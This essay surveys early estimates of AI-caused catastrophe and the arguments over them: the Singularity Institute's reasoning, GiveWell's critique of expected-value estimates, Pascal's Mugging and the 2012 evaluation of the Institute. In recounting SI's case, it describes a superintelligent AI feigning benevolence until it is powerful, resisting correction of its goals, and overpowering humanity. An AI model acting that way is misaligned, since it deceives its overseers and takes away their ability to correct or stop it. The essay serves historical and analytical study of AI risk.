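# Objections to High Estimates of AI Catastrophe Before 2015

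## The early estimates and the argument behind them

In the years after 2000, a small group of writers argued that artificial intelligence, once it passed the human level, would probably destroy humanity unless its designers took special care over its goals. They had in mind artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to match or surpass humans across the full range of mental tasks. Most of these writers had ties to the Singularity Institute (SI), a small Californian charity that renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2013. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded SI, wrote much of its case. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed similar worries at Oxford, where he directed the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research centre for threats to the human species.

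Critics of the high estimates before 2015 included the charity evaluator GiveWell and Holden Karnofsky, who helped run it; the economist Robin Hanson; and senior AI researchers who thought the danger remote. Paul Allen and Drew McDermott doubted that self-improving machines would necessarily improve faster and faster. Ben Goertzel, Pei Wang and Richard Loosemore, who were trying to build AGI, denied that catastrophe was the default outcome.

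### The published numbers

Many of the figures people quote from this period cover more than AI. The best known comes from Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), which considers any event that would wipe out intelligent life from Earth or permanently cripple its future. He set no date for the probability of such a disaster, but his subjective opinion was that "setting this probability lower than 25% would be misguided", and he thought the true figure might be much higher. AI was one of many risks he listed. Among the sudden disasters, which he ranked roughly by likelihood, "badly programmed superintelligence" came fourth, behind malicious use of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the shutdown of a computer simulation we might be living in.

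Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, published a bleaker-sounding number a year later in his book *Our Final Hour*. He wrote that the odds are "no better than fifty-fifty that our present civilization on Earth ..." until 2100, a line Robert Park quoted in *End of the world?*, his review for Issues in Science and Technology. The book includes superintelligent computers among its hazards, but in a newspaper article about his fears, *A planet on the brink of oblivion*, Rees (2003) wrote about engineered airborne viruses and the lone fanatic who might release one. His figure also concerns civilization, which could collapse with many people still alive.

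In *Dinosaurs, Dodos, Humans?* (2006), Bostrom gathered these figures and added one from the Canadian philosopher John Leslie, who put the risk of human extinction over the next five hundred years above 30%. Bostrom conceded that such numbers rely heavily on subjective judgment, and that people who think the risk is large may be more likely to write books about it.

The first useful estimate of the risk from AI alone comes from a July 2008 survey of participants at a conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford. They guessed at the chance of various disasters before 2100, and Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) reported the medians in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*. The median was 5% for extinction by superintelligent AI, the same as for nanotech weapons, and 19% for extinction from all causes. For AI, the medians were 10% for a disaster that kills at least a million people, 5% for at least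 a billion, and 5% for everyone. For nuclear war, the corresponding medians were 30%, 10% and 1%. Respondents seem to have thought that an AI able to kill a billion people would kill everyone. Sandberg and Bostrom advised taking the results with a grain of salt, because they had left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero, and suspected that several known biases had distorted the rest. The sample may also be unrepresentative, since the respondents had all chosen to attend a four-day conference about catastrophe.

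SI as an organisation avoided giving numerical estimates. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, SI's short official case, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) gave no probability of doom and said that predicting a good or bad outcome was not their job. Individuals were freer to give numbers. In a 2011 online exchange with the novelist Greg Egan, Yudkowsky wrote that the odds of badly done AI wiping us out were "easily larger than 10%". He would not attach a date, but he added that if the chance were below 1%, he would drop AI and turn to other neglected dangers first. Critics could have made more of that remark.

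Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a supporter of SI, put "the probability of us dying from an AGI disaster in double digits" in a May 2011 phone call, which Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) wrote up as an edited paraphrase. That same year, Shane Legg, who had recently co-founded the AI company DeepMind, answered an emailed question about the chance of human extinction within about a year of human-level AI. He wrote "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" and doubted that anybody had a good estimate. Legg's range assumes that human-level AI arrives, so it is not comparable with the 5% from Oxford, which accounts for the chance that it might not arrive before 2100.

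The same caution applies to a larger survey that Vincent Müller and Bostrom ran between 2012 and 2014, in which they told respondents to assume that human-level machines would exist. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten (2021), people in philosophy of AI and other speculative fields gave about a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe, and people in ordinary technical AI research gave about 7%.

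These numbers are higher than what most people then assumed, but lower than later estimates. Garfinkel (2022), in *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates*, pointed out that by 2022 Yudkowsky was publicly giving AI with the wrong goals a virtually 100% chance of killing everyone.

### The argument in steps

The clearest short statement of SI's reasoning is by a critic. Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, wrote down his impression of what SI believed in six points. Slightly shortened, they run:

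1. There is some chance that in the next 20 to 100 years somebody will create an AGI vastly more intelligent than humans.
2. This AGI will probably have a utility function, a rule that scores outcomes, and will act to get the highest score it can.
3. Superior intelligence will give it so much power that it can remake the world to raise its score, and humans will be unable to stop it.
4. Everything therefore hangs on whether the utility function fits reasonably well with what humans want. If it does, the AGI is "Friendly" and changes the world for the better. If it does not, the AGI is "Unfriendly" and in effect wipes humanity out, or worse.
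5. Without great care the function will be Unfriendly, because the things humans value are a tiny part of the things that are possible.
6. The crucial task is therefore a theory of Friendliness, which SI could use to build an AGI itself or pass on to others who are building one.

Most of these points are claims about machines, but the sixth is a recommendation. Someone could accept the first five and still think a theory of Friendliness is a poor use of money.

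SI's own paper gives the reasons behind the estimates. Yudkowsky and colleagues worry that a superintelligent AI would be indifferent to humans, and they dismiss the robot rebellion of science fiction, in which machines come to resent their masters. Humans need scarce resources to survive, above all energy, and a superintelligent AI that could harvest the available solar, chemical and nuclear energy might have other uses for it. Bostrom had given a simplified example in 2002, in which we tell a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. Yudkowsky and colleagues add that testing might not catch the problem, because an AI with unsafe goals might imitate benevolence until it was powerful, so that its makers wouldn't destroy it and end its pursuit of those goals.

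They offer little support for the second point. They cite the computer scientist Steve Omohundro for the claim that many AIs will tend toward maximizing some goal, and give one example, that AIs which evolve under selection would come to value their own reproduction over supporting humans. In this debate, an agent is a machine that chooses actions and carries them out to reach a goal. One of the main disputes became whether AGI has to be an agent or could simply calculate options and show them to a person.

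Yudkowsky and colleagues argued the third point in more detail. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good had proposed that a machine smart enough to improve its own design would keep finding further improvements and leave human intelligence far behind, a process he called an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky and colleagues described two opposing effects. Each improvement makes the AI better at finding the next one, but the easy improvements are found first, so returns may shrink. They expected the first effect to win, at least for a while. If software is the bottleneck, there may be plenty of hardware to run many fast copies of the right program by the time somebody writes it. Humans, as the first species able to build a technological civilization, are also "possibly" the dumbest such species, which would leave a lot of room for greater intelligence. The first AI with human-like research skill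 might therefore reach superintelligence before researchers and policy-makers could develop safety measures. People in the debate came to call the extreme version "foom", an explosion inside a single project, fast enough for that project's AI to overpower the rest of the world.

Karnofsky's summary doesn't state this speed, but implies it in the claim that humans will be unable to stop the machine. Much of the later criticism targeted the assumed speed. SI itself wrote only that the explosion "may be sudden". It was just as cautious about the date, acknowledging that because nobody knew how to build human-level AI, nobody could be confident that it would arrive within a few decades, or rule that out.

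The last two points assume that an AI will usually try to keep its goals. Gandhi does not want to kill people, so he would refuse a pill that would make him want to. Yudkowsky and colleagues expected most utility functions to be stable in the same way, since an AI that foresees the result of altering its goals will judge the change by its current goals. This helps a designer who gets the goals right but is very bad for one who gets them slightly wrong, because the AI will resist having the mistake corrected. Yudkowsky and colleagues also did not think that anyone could simply write down the right goals, because human values change and are complicated in ways that people cannot see by looking inward. They remarked that an AI with the fixed morals of 1800 might now be fighting to bring back slavery. They hoped for a machine that would learn human values by observing and questioning people,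 and would do what we would ask of it if we knew more and thought faster.

### Where an objection can strike

An objector may reject the estimate itself, a premise behind it, the inference that it calls for action, or its source.

A critic can attack the figure by saying that it is too high, or that nobody is in a position to give one, without identifying the step in the argument that fails. Legg, who was sympathetic to SI, made this kind of objection when he doubted that anybody had a good estimate. A critic can also attack a premise, such as the sudden explosion, by arguing that it is false or much less likely than SI supposed.

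A critic can accept the probability estimate and still deny that it gives anyone a reason to fund SI or study Friendliness. Supporters often argued from the estimate to action using explicit expected value, multiplying a guessed probability by the size of the stakes without allowing for how rough the guess was. Bostrom appealed to the stakes in 2002 when he wrote that even a probability of about 1% would merit very serious attention. Yudkowsky's rule was stricter, since he would have moved on if the probability were below 1%.

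Attacks on the source question the record or motives of the people who make the estimate, or how they came to be the ones making it. In 2022, Garfinkel urged people not to defer too much to Yudkowsky and listed Yudkowsky's failed forecasts, including that nanotechnology would soon cause extinction and that his own team would build AGI before 2010. Bostrom's remark about who writes books on extinction is the same kind of objection, made against his own side.

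Some arithmetic shows how differently these attacks behave. The numbers here are invented and belong to nobody in the debate. Suppose the chance of AGI this century is 0.5. If AGI comes, the chance of a sudden jump to overwhelming power is 0.5. If it jumps, the chance that it is an agent is 0.8, and if it is an agent, the chance that its goals are incompatible with ours is 0.9. Then:

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.18

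Each factor assumes that the earlier events have happened, so the factors can be multiplied. The estimate also includes an implicit fifth factor, equal to 1, because it assumes that an overpowering agent with incompatible goals would destroy humanity.

If a critic persuades us that a sudden jump is very unlikely, and we cut that factor from 0.5 to 0.05, the product falls to 0.018. AI would still stay on the agenda under Yudkowsky's rule, because 1.8% is above 1%. The probability of a jump would have to fall below about 0.028 to change that. A critic who says instead that nobody should give money based on such guesses leaves the 0.18 unchanged. An objection to the source doesn't change any of the four factors either, but it gives a listener reason to move part of the way back toward their earlier estimate. If that was 1%, and they now give SI's reasoning half the weight, they end up at 9.5%.

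The 0.18 covers only one route to catastrophe, in which an AGI arrives, jumps, acts for itself and has the wrong goals, so the total risk could be higher. Karnofsky and Tallinn discussed other routes in 2011. Tallinn raised the possibility that scientists could upload their minds to computers and then race through their own AGI project at superhuman speed. Karnofsky was more worried about a person using a powerful question-answering machine to take over the world than about the machine acting on its own. Dario Amodei, who was on the same call and later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, suspected that the danger, if there was one, might look very different from the one SI was trying to prevent. Estimating the total requires the method Bostrom described in 2002, which is to assign a probability to each way of failing and add the probabilities up.

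Suppose an AGI that arrives without a sudden jump still has a 0.1 chance of ending in catastrophe by some other path. If the probability of a jump is 0.5, this slower path adds 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.025, for a total of 0.205. If the critic lowers that probability to 0.05, the slower path contributes 0.5 × 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.0475, and the total is 0.0655. This cuts the risk from SI's route by a factor of ten but the overall risk by a factor of only about three, and nearly three quarters of the remaining risk comes from a path that SI's argument did not describe.

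## GiveWell's objection to multiplying small chances by enormous stakes

Someone who accepts a 6% or a 20% risk of catastrophe still has to decide what to do about it. GiveWell looks for charities with strong evidence that they do a lot of good per dollar. In 2011 its staff kept meeting people who argued that saving the human race is worth so much that "any imaginable probability of success" makes a charity working to prevent extinction the best one to support.

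About seven billion people were alive in 2011, so a gift with a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing extinction would save seven lives on average. If the donor also counts everyone who might be born later, the gift still looks like a good use of money with a chance a million times smaller. No plausible guess at the chance seems low enough to change that conclusion, so the donor has little reason to check whether the guess is accurate.

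Karnofsky criticized this reasoning, which he called the explicit expected-value approach, in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). Its followers admit that their estimates are rough, but take them at face value because they seem as likely to be too low as too high. Most of Karnofsky's examples did not involve extinction. One was a calculation that lobbying for foreign aid was between 8 and 22 times as good an investment as the health charity VillageReach. In each case, he objected that donors ranked their options by estimated value and ignored how reliable each estimate was. Under this approach, someone who could save a drowning child by ruining a $1,000 suit should let the child drown if they make a wild guess that $1,000 of medical research would save two lives.

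### Pascal's Mugging

The extreme case is a puzzle that Yudkowsky named Pascal's Mugging, after Blaise Pascal's argument that belief in God is a good bet because the possible reward is infinite. A stranger asks you for five dollars and says that if you refuse, he will use magic powers to harm a quadrillion people. You are nearly certain that he is lying, but you allow one chance in a trillion that he isn't. Refusing him then harms a thousand people on average, and five dollars is a small price to prevent that. If you lower the chance, he can threaten more people.

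Hardly anyone thinks you should pay the mugger. Yudkowsky didn't, and said he had invented the term "Pascal's mugging" to illustrate a fallacy. It is much harder to say where the arithmetic goes wrong, and whether the same mistake undermines the case for donating to prevent extinction.

### Karnofsky's adjustment

Karnofsky begins his answer with how the website BeerAdvocate ranks beers. The site gives every beer ten imaginary reviews at the average score, 3.66 out of 5, in addition to its real ones. A beer with three five-star reviews scores (3 × 5 + 10 × 3.66) / 13, or about 3.97. A beer with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 scores about 4.70, so it ranks well above the first. This method moves every score toward the average, and the effect is stronger for beers with fewer reviews.

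Karnofsky wanted donors to do the same with estimates of how much good a gift does. He used these steps:

1. Before looking at any estimate, the donor has a prior, a view of how much good gifts usually do. Karnofsky gave it a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Zero stands for the average gift, not for a useless one, and 1 stands for a gift one standard deviation better than average.
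2. Somebody estimates that a particular gift has value X in these units. The estimate is so rough that the truth could easily be 0 or 2X, so its error has a standard deviation of X.
3. The donor combines the two by Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a belief on new evidence. Dario Amodei wrote up the analysis for GiveWell. When both curves are normal, the revised mean is the average of the two means, each weighted by the inverse of its variance (the square of its standard deviation).

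The prior has variance 1, so it gets a weight of 1. The estimate has variance X², so it gets a weight of 1/X². The adjusted value is therefore:

(1 × 0 + (1/X²) × X) / (1 + 1/X²) = X / (X² + 1)

The adjusted value is highest when the estimate X is 1, where it reaches 0.5, and it falls as X grows beyond that. It is 10/101, or about 0.099, when X = 10, and 1,000/1,000,001, or about 0.001, when X = 1,000. Beyond X = 1, a donor therefore has less reason to act on a bigger claim, so a mugger who threatens a quadrillion people deserves less attention than one who threatens a single person.

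Karnofsky thought this showed that the usual defence of long shots is less conservative than it sounds. Its supporters say that even if an estimated value of X is 99.99% likely to be wrong, one ten-thousandth of X is still a great deal. If X is a million, that reasoning leaves a value of 100, while Karnofsky's formula leaves about a millionth.

### Does the error grow with the claim?

The surprising part of this result, that larger claims count for less, comes from the second step. If the error has some other standard deviation s, the same weighting gives X / (s² + 1). For example, if s stays at 10 however large the claim is, the adjusted value is X/101. This is much smaller than X but grows in proportion to it, so a large enough claim still outweighs the alternatives.

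Karnofsky defended the assumption in a follow-up that November, GiveWell's *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry*. When the error equals the estimate, there is always a 16% chance that the true value is average or worse, however grand the claim. He thought that chance should stay the same for all back-of-the-envelope estimates. In the comments the philosopher Toby Ord agreed that the error should rise with the estimate but doubted that it should rise so fast, and he suggested X/2 or the square root of X as alternatives. The choice matters a great deal:

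| Claimed value X | Error equal to X | Error equal to √X | Error fixed at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0099 |
| 10 | 0.099 | 0.91 | 0.099 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.999 | 9.9 |

With an error of X/2, the curve still rises and then falls, but it peaks at 1 instead of 0.5. With an error of √X, it never falls and never exceeds 1. In general, larger claims eventually count for less only if the variance of the error grows faster than the claim.

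Karnofsky has the stronger argument in this exchange when the estimates really are guesses. If the error stays at 10 while the claim is 1,000, the claim lies a hundred standard deviations above zero, so the person making the estimate is almost certain that the gift is better than average. Multiplying several guesses together can't justify that certainty. Another commenter, Ron Noble, raised a fairer objection to the bell curve itself. The curve is symmetrical, so the more good a charity seems to do, the more harm Karnofsky's donor must think it might do. Karnofsky replied that the problem disappears if the donor applies the method to the logarithm of the good done.

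The formula also shows that a charity can earn a higher rating when several independent estimates agree. If K independent estimates all come out at X, each with an error of X, their combined error is X/√K and the adjusted value is KX / (X² + K), which peaks at √K/2. Four independent estimates therefore double the highest possible adjusted value, and a hundred multiply it by ten. Karnofsky concluded that when information is poor, donors should focus on improving it by checking a charity's story from as many angles as possible. He warned that formal estimates of the same charity are rarely independent, since they tend to share data and assumptions.

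GiveWell still makes a similar adjustment, although Karnofsky had doubted that anyone could often do so by explicit calculation. GiveWell's *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* describes how its staff reduce the treatment effects they use for vitamin A supplements to what they find plausible, and check costs against several sources. They do this to guard against the optimizer's curse, which is that the highest of many noisy estimates is probably too high.

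### Fat tails

Carl Shulman, who co-wrote SI's 2010 paper, objected to Karnofsky's use of a normal distribution as his prior. A normal distribution has thin tails, so it gives almost no probability to values far from the average. A charity has a one in tens of thousands chance of being more than four standard deviations above the average, and a one in hundreds of billions chance of being more than seven above it. Yet vaccination in poor countries appears to save lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical spending in rich ones. Someone who took Karnofsky's prior literally could not believe, even in hindsight, that eradicating smallpox did far more good than an ordinary charity.

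Shulman also argued that the prior leads to an absurd conclusion. If humanity survives to settle other stars, then the few million dollars a year that astronomers spent on tracking dangerous asteroids did an immense amount of good. The prior all but rules out any charity doing that much good, so it implies that humanity is almost certainly doomed, which nobody should be able to conclude without empirical evidence.

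Karnofsky conceded that a normal prior over lives saved was unreasonable, and said he had chosen it to keep the mathematics simple. He preferred a log-normal prior, in which the logarithm of the good done follows a bell curve. High values raise the average more under this prior, but the adjusted average still rises and then falls as the claim grows. If the prior and the error keep the same form in natural logarithms, the adjusted average peaks at about 2.2 times the typical charity, when a charity claims about 5 times. For larger claims it falls back toward 1.65 times, which is what the donor expected of any charity beforehand.

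Ord thought that even the log-normal tail was too thin for smallpox. Karnofsky thought the crucial question was whether the probability of having an impact of at least X falls faster than X rises. He believed his conclusions hold if it does. If it doesn't, vast, improbable outcomes dominate every decision, and one should pay the mugger. He said he had not proved this.

### Steven Kaas's reply

The longest reply came two years later in Steven Kaas's *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity* (2013), a post that SI, by then renamed MIRI, had paid for. Kaas accepted that donors should distrust rough estimates and asked how much distrust would change the decision. He considered a simple case where either the estimate for a charity is right or the charity achieves nothing. Anna Salamon of SI had estimated that research on AI risk saves about eight existing lives per dollar,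 or roughly one per ten cents. Kaas took foreign aid to save one life per $1,000. On these figures, AI risk research saves more lives per dollar in expectation unless the chance that Salamon's estimate is right is below about one in 10,000. If future generations count, the chance would have to be far lower.

He also tried a prior that meets Karnofsky's condition, with a tail that shrinks faster than the impact grows. Under this prior, among charities spending a million dollars, one in a thousand saves at least 1,000 lives, and one in a million saves at least 100,000. When each impact is multiplied by its probability, the more ambitious charity starts only ten times behind. Kaas pointed out that people become sure of far less likely things every day. If you run into a friend in a foreign city, the odds against meeting that person may have been billions to one, but you are soon sure who it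 is.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a low prior settles the matter, but a weaker defence of the original estimate. Kaas's bet works only if the chance that the estimate is right doesn't shrink as the claim gets bigger, which Karnofsky disputed. A mugger would pass the same test if we gave him one chance in 10,000 of telling the truth. Seeing a friend's face is strong evidence because strangers rarely look just like your friends, whereas mistaken calculations about saving the world are easy to produce. Karnofsky told critics in 2011 that many actions would have looked enormously valuable in a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and that few had turned out that way. Kaas answered that if each had a 10% chance of success, a few failures would prove little.

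Karnofsky replied under the post that he agreed with its title. He said his prior was about the merit of one action compared with others, and he had never meant to assign a tiny probability to any particular event. He added that even foreign aid might have a small chance of an enormous effect on the long-run future, through the later consequences of the lives it saves, so a charity working to prevent extinction might not be so much better.

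### What Karnofsky was and was not claiming

In *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty*, Karnofsky (2014) listed and answered common misreadings of his argument. He did not oppose speculative long shots, and considered GiveWell itself one. He did not think people should push an uncertain probability down toward zero. He also did not think the adjustment was enough to rule out charities that work on human extinction, a cause he had long considered promising.

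Karnofsky rejected a particular chain of reasoning. A donor has no idea how likely a gift is to save 10^50 future lives but, to avoid overconfidence, refuses to put the chance below one in a million. The donor multiplies the two numbers, gets 10^44 expected lives, and concludes with great confidence that the gift is overwhelmingly valuable, despite having started from ignorance. Karnofsky proposed instead that the donor treat the calculation as one model among several, alongside the record of similar actions and the opinion of experts, and give it less weight the more its answer might change with better information. A calculation that could give almost any answer would then barely change the donor's mind.

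He maintained that none of this depended on thin tails and gave a worked example with fat ones. In a note added that July, he explained that the example used medians because the means of such fat-tailed distributions came out unrealistically high. This weakens his claim, because expected value is a mean, and the argument for long shots rests on the rare, huge outcomes that a median leaves out. He said his points also applied to means but gave no distribution that showed it.

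### SI's answer: the chance is not small

Karnofsky had also posted his 2011 argument on LessWrong, the discussion site Yudkowsky founded, and SI's leaders answered him there. Michael Vassar, then SI's president, said he reasoned as Karnofsky did and that explicit expected-value reasoning was a straw man. Yudkowsky wrote that he had told people at SI "over and over" to stop using arguments from a small probability of a large impact, and Luke Muehlhauser, who soon became SI's executive director, confirmed this. So some people at SI had been making the argument, and it was not a straw man.

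Yudkowsky thought that anyone who couldn't argue for at least a medium probability shouldn't bother. He believed that AI would very probably have an enormous impact and that people could do something about it, so he did not see himself as multiplying tiny chances by huge stakes. Vassar expected that enough capable people would solve the problem if they worked on it for a couple of decades.

In the comments on Kaas's post, Yudkowsky went through the guesses behind Salamon's estimate. She had put the chance of AI eventually arriving at 80%, the chance that it kills us without safeguards at 80%, the chance that we manage safeguards at 40%, and the chance that current work is the reason we manage them at 30%. The product is a little under 8%. Yudkowsky didn't endorse every factor, but he said that sane people act on such odds whenever they found an internet company. Another commenter objected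 to the 30%, arguing that a donor to MIRI would have to believe that our survival depends on this one organisation.

Kaas and Yudkowsky both separated the chance that a whole effort succeeds from the chance that one donation makes the difference. Suppose a billion-dollar programme has an 8% chance of preventing a catastrophe. If every dollar contributes equally, a $1,000 gift has less than one chance in ten million of being decisive. Gifts to medical research or political campaigns also have tiny chances of being decisive, but people don't call them Pascal's muggings.

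Karnofsky's objection therefore applies to the inference from a probability of catastrophe to a donation, not to the probability itself. SI's answer doesn't fully address it, because he objected to more than tiny chances. In 2011 he told a critic that he would also heavily discount a "1% chance of saving the world". The 8% depends on guesses about what SI's work would achieve, which are as rough as the guesses about AI. When Karnofsky advised donors against SI in 2012, he relied on more specific complaints.

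### Later philosophy

Philosophers have since asked whether a tiny chance of a vast good should ever outweigh a certain but modest one, even when we know the chance exactly. Bradley Monton argued in 2019 that people should treat sufficiently small probabilities as zero. Hayden Wilkinson, in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022), replied that those who refuse every such gamble face worse problems, such as judgments that change with absurdly small differences in probability. Nick Beckstead, who had commented on both of Karnofsky's arguments, proved with Teruji Thomas in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* that any theory of how to value gambles must accept one of three unwelcome conclusions. It may favour giving up a sure thing, however good, for a minute chance of something enormous. It may permit people to pass up any gain, however large, to avoid a minute increase in risk.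 Or it must deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

Karnofsky's adjustment doesn't settle that dispute, because his objection concerned the quality of the estimate. In 2014 he wrote that he would pay a dollar for a reliable 10-in-N chance of saving N lives, even if N were astronomically large. He would not pay a stranger in the street who merely claimed to offer that chance.

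## GiveWell's 2012 evaluation of the Singularity Institute

Karnofsky's objection to explicit expected value estimates would have applied to any charity with an ambitious enough aim. He also raised objections specific to SI in the May 2012 post that contains the six-point summary of its beliefs.

### How a charity evaluator came to assess SI

GiveWell mostly studied charities working on health and poverty abroad, but people kept asking its staff about SI. In GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010), Karnofsky wrote that AI carried "enormous risks and upsides" and that it was a shame so many people laughed the subject off. He still did not think SI was a good use of donors' money. Pressed in the comments, he said he couldn't comfortably put SI's chance of success above any particular threshold, however tiny.

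Karnofsky (2011) interviewed Jasen Murray and others at SI that February. SI was spending about $500,000 a year on theoretical work, a programme for visiting fellows, attempts to publish in academic journals, and two books on rationality that Yudkowsky was writing. It had no immediate plans for more money, so Karnofsky wanted to know whether to tell existing donors that SI was a "hold" or a "sell". He told them he agreed with many of their most controversial views, including that Unfriendly AI was a threat to humanity's existence, but he doubted that this team, working in this way, could do much about it. Few eminent people explicitly endorsed SI, and he saw no achievements he considered impressive. He suggested that if its staff had rare insight into AGI, they should be able to sell something harmless along the way, such as a speech-recognition or translation program. They replied that releasing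 general insights might help somebody else build an Unfriendly AI first.

SI's staff also mentioned Jaan Tallinn, who had spent several days in the San Francisco Bay Area looking for a good rebuttal to SI's ideas and found none. When Karnofsky and Tallinn spoke in May 2011, Karnofsky said that designing safety tools so early was "a bit like trying to design Facebook before the Internet was in use". Tallinn compared himself to someone with a terminal disease, for whom a premature search for a cure is better than doing nothing. Karnofsky argued that SI's work would matter only if a superhuman machine appeared practically overnight and was a program that rewrote its own source code. This also had to happen before better tools for thinking about intelligence made SI's theories obsolete, or someone with a powerful computer gained control of some decisive technology. In a comment reproduced in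 *GiveWell interview with major SIAI donor Jaan Tallinn*, Karnofsky concluded that he and Tallinn differed less about programming than about how to handle uncertainty, conjunctions and low probabilities, and about how people would use AI.

That September GiveWell announced GiveWell Labs, which could consider any kind of giving, including donations to SI. The May 2012 post explained why GiveWell still had no plans to recommend SI. Karnofsky's colleagues agreed with that decision, but he asked readers to attribute the specific arguments to him alone. Instead of using GiveWell's blog, he published the post on LessWrong, where SI's supporters would see it.

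### A 90% risk from an AI its makers believe is Friendly

Karnofsky asked readers to suppose that SI gets nearly everything it wants. It builds an AGI far more powerful than humans, writes a formal argument that the machine's goals are Friendly, and has a hundred of the world's most intelligent and experienced people check the argument before switching the machine on. He estimated a more than 90% chance that the outcome would still be about as bad as one caused by an Unfriendly AI.

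Karnofsky admitted that he had no tight argument for the number. He cited Wei Dai, a LessWrong commenter, who pointed out that cryptographers often prove a scheme secure and later find an error in the proof or in their formal definition of security. They still make these mistakes after decades of practice, and proving an AGI Friendly looks harder. Karnofsky thought Dai's comment understated the risk. The programmers might translate their values into code perfectly, but the values themselves might lead to disaster. Even with sound goals, the AGI's model of the world might contain a flaw that shows up only after the AGI has greatly changed its surroundings. SI itself argued that a small error in the values, the code or the world model could be fatal.

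The number was based on a general belief that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them. Launching the AGI would mean placing "the world's largest bet on a highly complex theory" without experimenting first.

The figure is conditional on AGI existing, being overwhelmingly powerful, acting on its own, and being launched untested by its makers. Under those conditions, Karnofsky was about as pessimistic as anyone at SI. He used the figure to argue that SI's work would increase the danger if it had any effect, because SI was laying the groundwork for such a launch. Ordinary software, which displays its results and leaves people to act on them, seemed much safer to him.

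Whether that conclusion follows depends on what would happen without SI. Suppose launching an untested agent without a Friendliness theory has a 99.9% chance of ending in catastrophe, and the theory cuts this to 90%. If somebody is going to launch one anyway, the theory makes survival a hundred times more likely. But if nobody would launch one without the confidence the theory gives them, the theory increases the risk of catastrophe. Karnofsky's figure is consistent with both cases.

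### A 90% chance that the distinction won't matter

Karnofsky's other number comes from his objection that SI's scenario was "far more specific and conjunctive than it appears at first glance". A conjunctive scenario needs several things to be true together, so it is less likely than any one of them. He singled out the assumption of a "discrete jump" from ordinary software to AGI. Specialised programs were already overtaking people in one domain after another, and he saw no reason for this gradual process to end in a jump.

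Karnofsky described several ways SI's theory might turn out not to be needed. Specialised tools might improve people's ability to think about AGI, or change the world, so much that any earlier theory becomes useless. Or AI might make a jump in ability, but in a machine that is already friendly. As far as he knew, the makers of Watson, IBM's quiz-playing program, could judge its intelligence only by checking whether it gave the answers a well-informed person would give. If programmers call a system intelligent when it does what seems good to them, he suggested, a successful AGI project might produce a friendly machine without any theory of Friendliness.

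He therefore put the probability that SI's concept of Friendly and Unfriendly goals will end up "essentially nonsensical, irrelevant and/or unimportant" at over 90%.

Only the last of those possibilities, in which friendliness comes built in, is reassuring, so this is not a 90% chance that everything will be fine. A world changed beyond recognition may be wonderful or ruined, and Karnofsky gave no odds for either. He had also told Tallinn that even a machine that only made predictions would be very dangerous in the wrong hands.

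Some invented numbers show how little the two figures settle. Suppose SI's framework has a 10% chance of applying, about the most that Karnofsky's estimate allows. Suppose that in half of those cases somebody launches an all-powerful agent, and that 90% of the launches end in catastrophe. In the remaining 90% of futures, suppose that AI causes a catastrophe in some other way 5% of the time. The total risk is:

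0.1 × 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.09

Now give SI's framework a 1% chance of applying and the other kinds of disaster 0.1%:

0.01 × 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.001 ≈ 0.0055

Both calculations are consistent with what Karnofsky wrote. The first gives a risk of 9%, close to Yudkowsky's 2011 figure, and the second falls below his 1% threshold for working on AI. So the 2012 post doesn't imply either a low or a high estimate of the risk of AI catastrophe.

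The second figure is harder to defend. Karnofsky justified it by saying that "we know very little about the course of future artificial intelligence", which is a good reason to distrust any detailed story. But if "Friendly" just means that a powerful machine does things people can live with, a more than 90% chance that this won't matter is a bold forecast from someone who says we know so little. The figure is more plausible if it refers to SI's particular project of developing a theory that tells designers how to write a safe utility function in advance.

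### The objections he thought minor

Karnofsky also listed some doubts that sceptics usually put first. AGI might not be close enough to matter yet, or other dangers might be closer. It might be less powerful than SI supposed. Even a very powerful Unfriendly AI might prefer negotiating with humans to attacking them. He pointed out that we are far more intelligent than mosquitoes, care nothing for their welfare and would like to be rid of them in at least some places, yet haven't managed it. If honest trade with mosquitoes were possible, he argued, we might well prefer it.

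Karnofsky's comparison is less reassuring than he made it sound, because mosquitoes survive only because we can't yet kill them all, and SI was worried about a machine far more powerful than we are. Tallinn had already given him a better comparison, the many species that humans have wiped out as a side effect of doing something else. It fits SI's argument better because SI, too, was concerned with indifference rather than hostility.

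Karnofsky, GiveWell's spokesman on AI, did not think that uncertainty about when AGI would arrive, or how powerful it would be, was a good enough reason to turn SI down. If these had been the only objections, he wrote, "I would find its scenario likely enough to warrant investment in". This remark is better evidence of his view of the risk than either of the 90% figures.

### The judgement of the organisation

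Half of the post is about SI as a charity. GiveWell normally judged charities by whether they were repeating something that had worked before. SI wasn't, so Karnofsky felt he had to judge its people.

SI's supporters cited the investor Peter Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil as endorsers, but after hearing both men speak, Karnofsky suspected they disagreed with SI. Thiel wanted innovation in general to speed up, and Kurzweil seemed to think safety would come from transparency and strong institutions. Karnofsky also thought SI had passed up chances to test its abilities in practice, for example by producing a commercial product. SI's staff and admirers believed they were unusually rational, but he knew of no good evidence for this. He thought the belief led them to fault their critics' reasoning when they should have been improving their own arguments. SI's stated goal was to build Friendly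 AI or work out the theory for it, but its staff seemed to spend most of their time on blog posts and rationality training.

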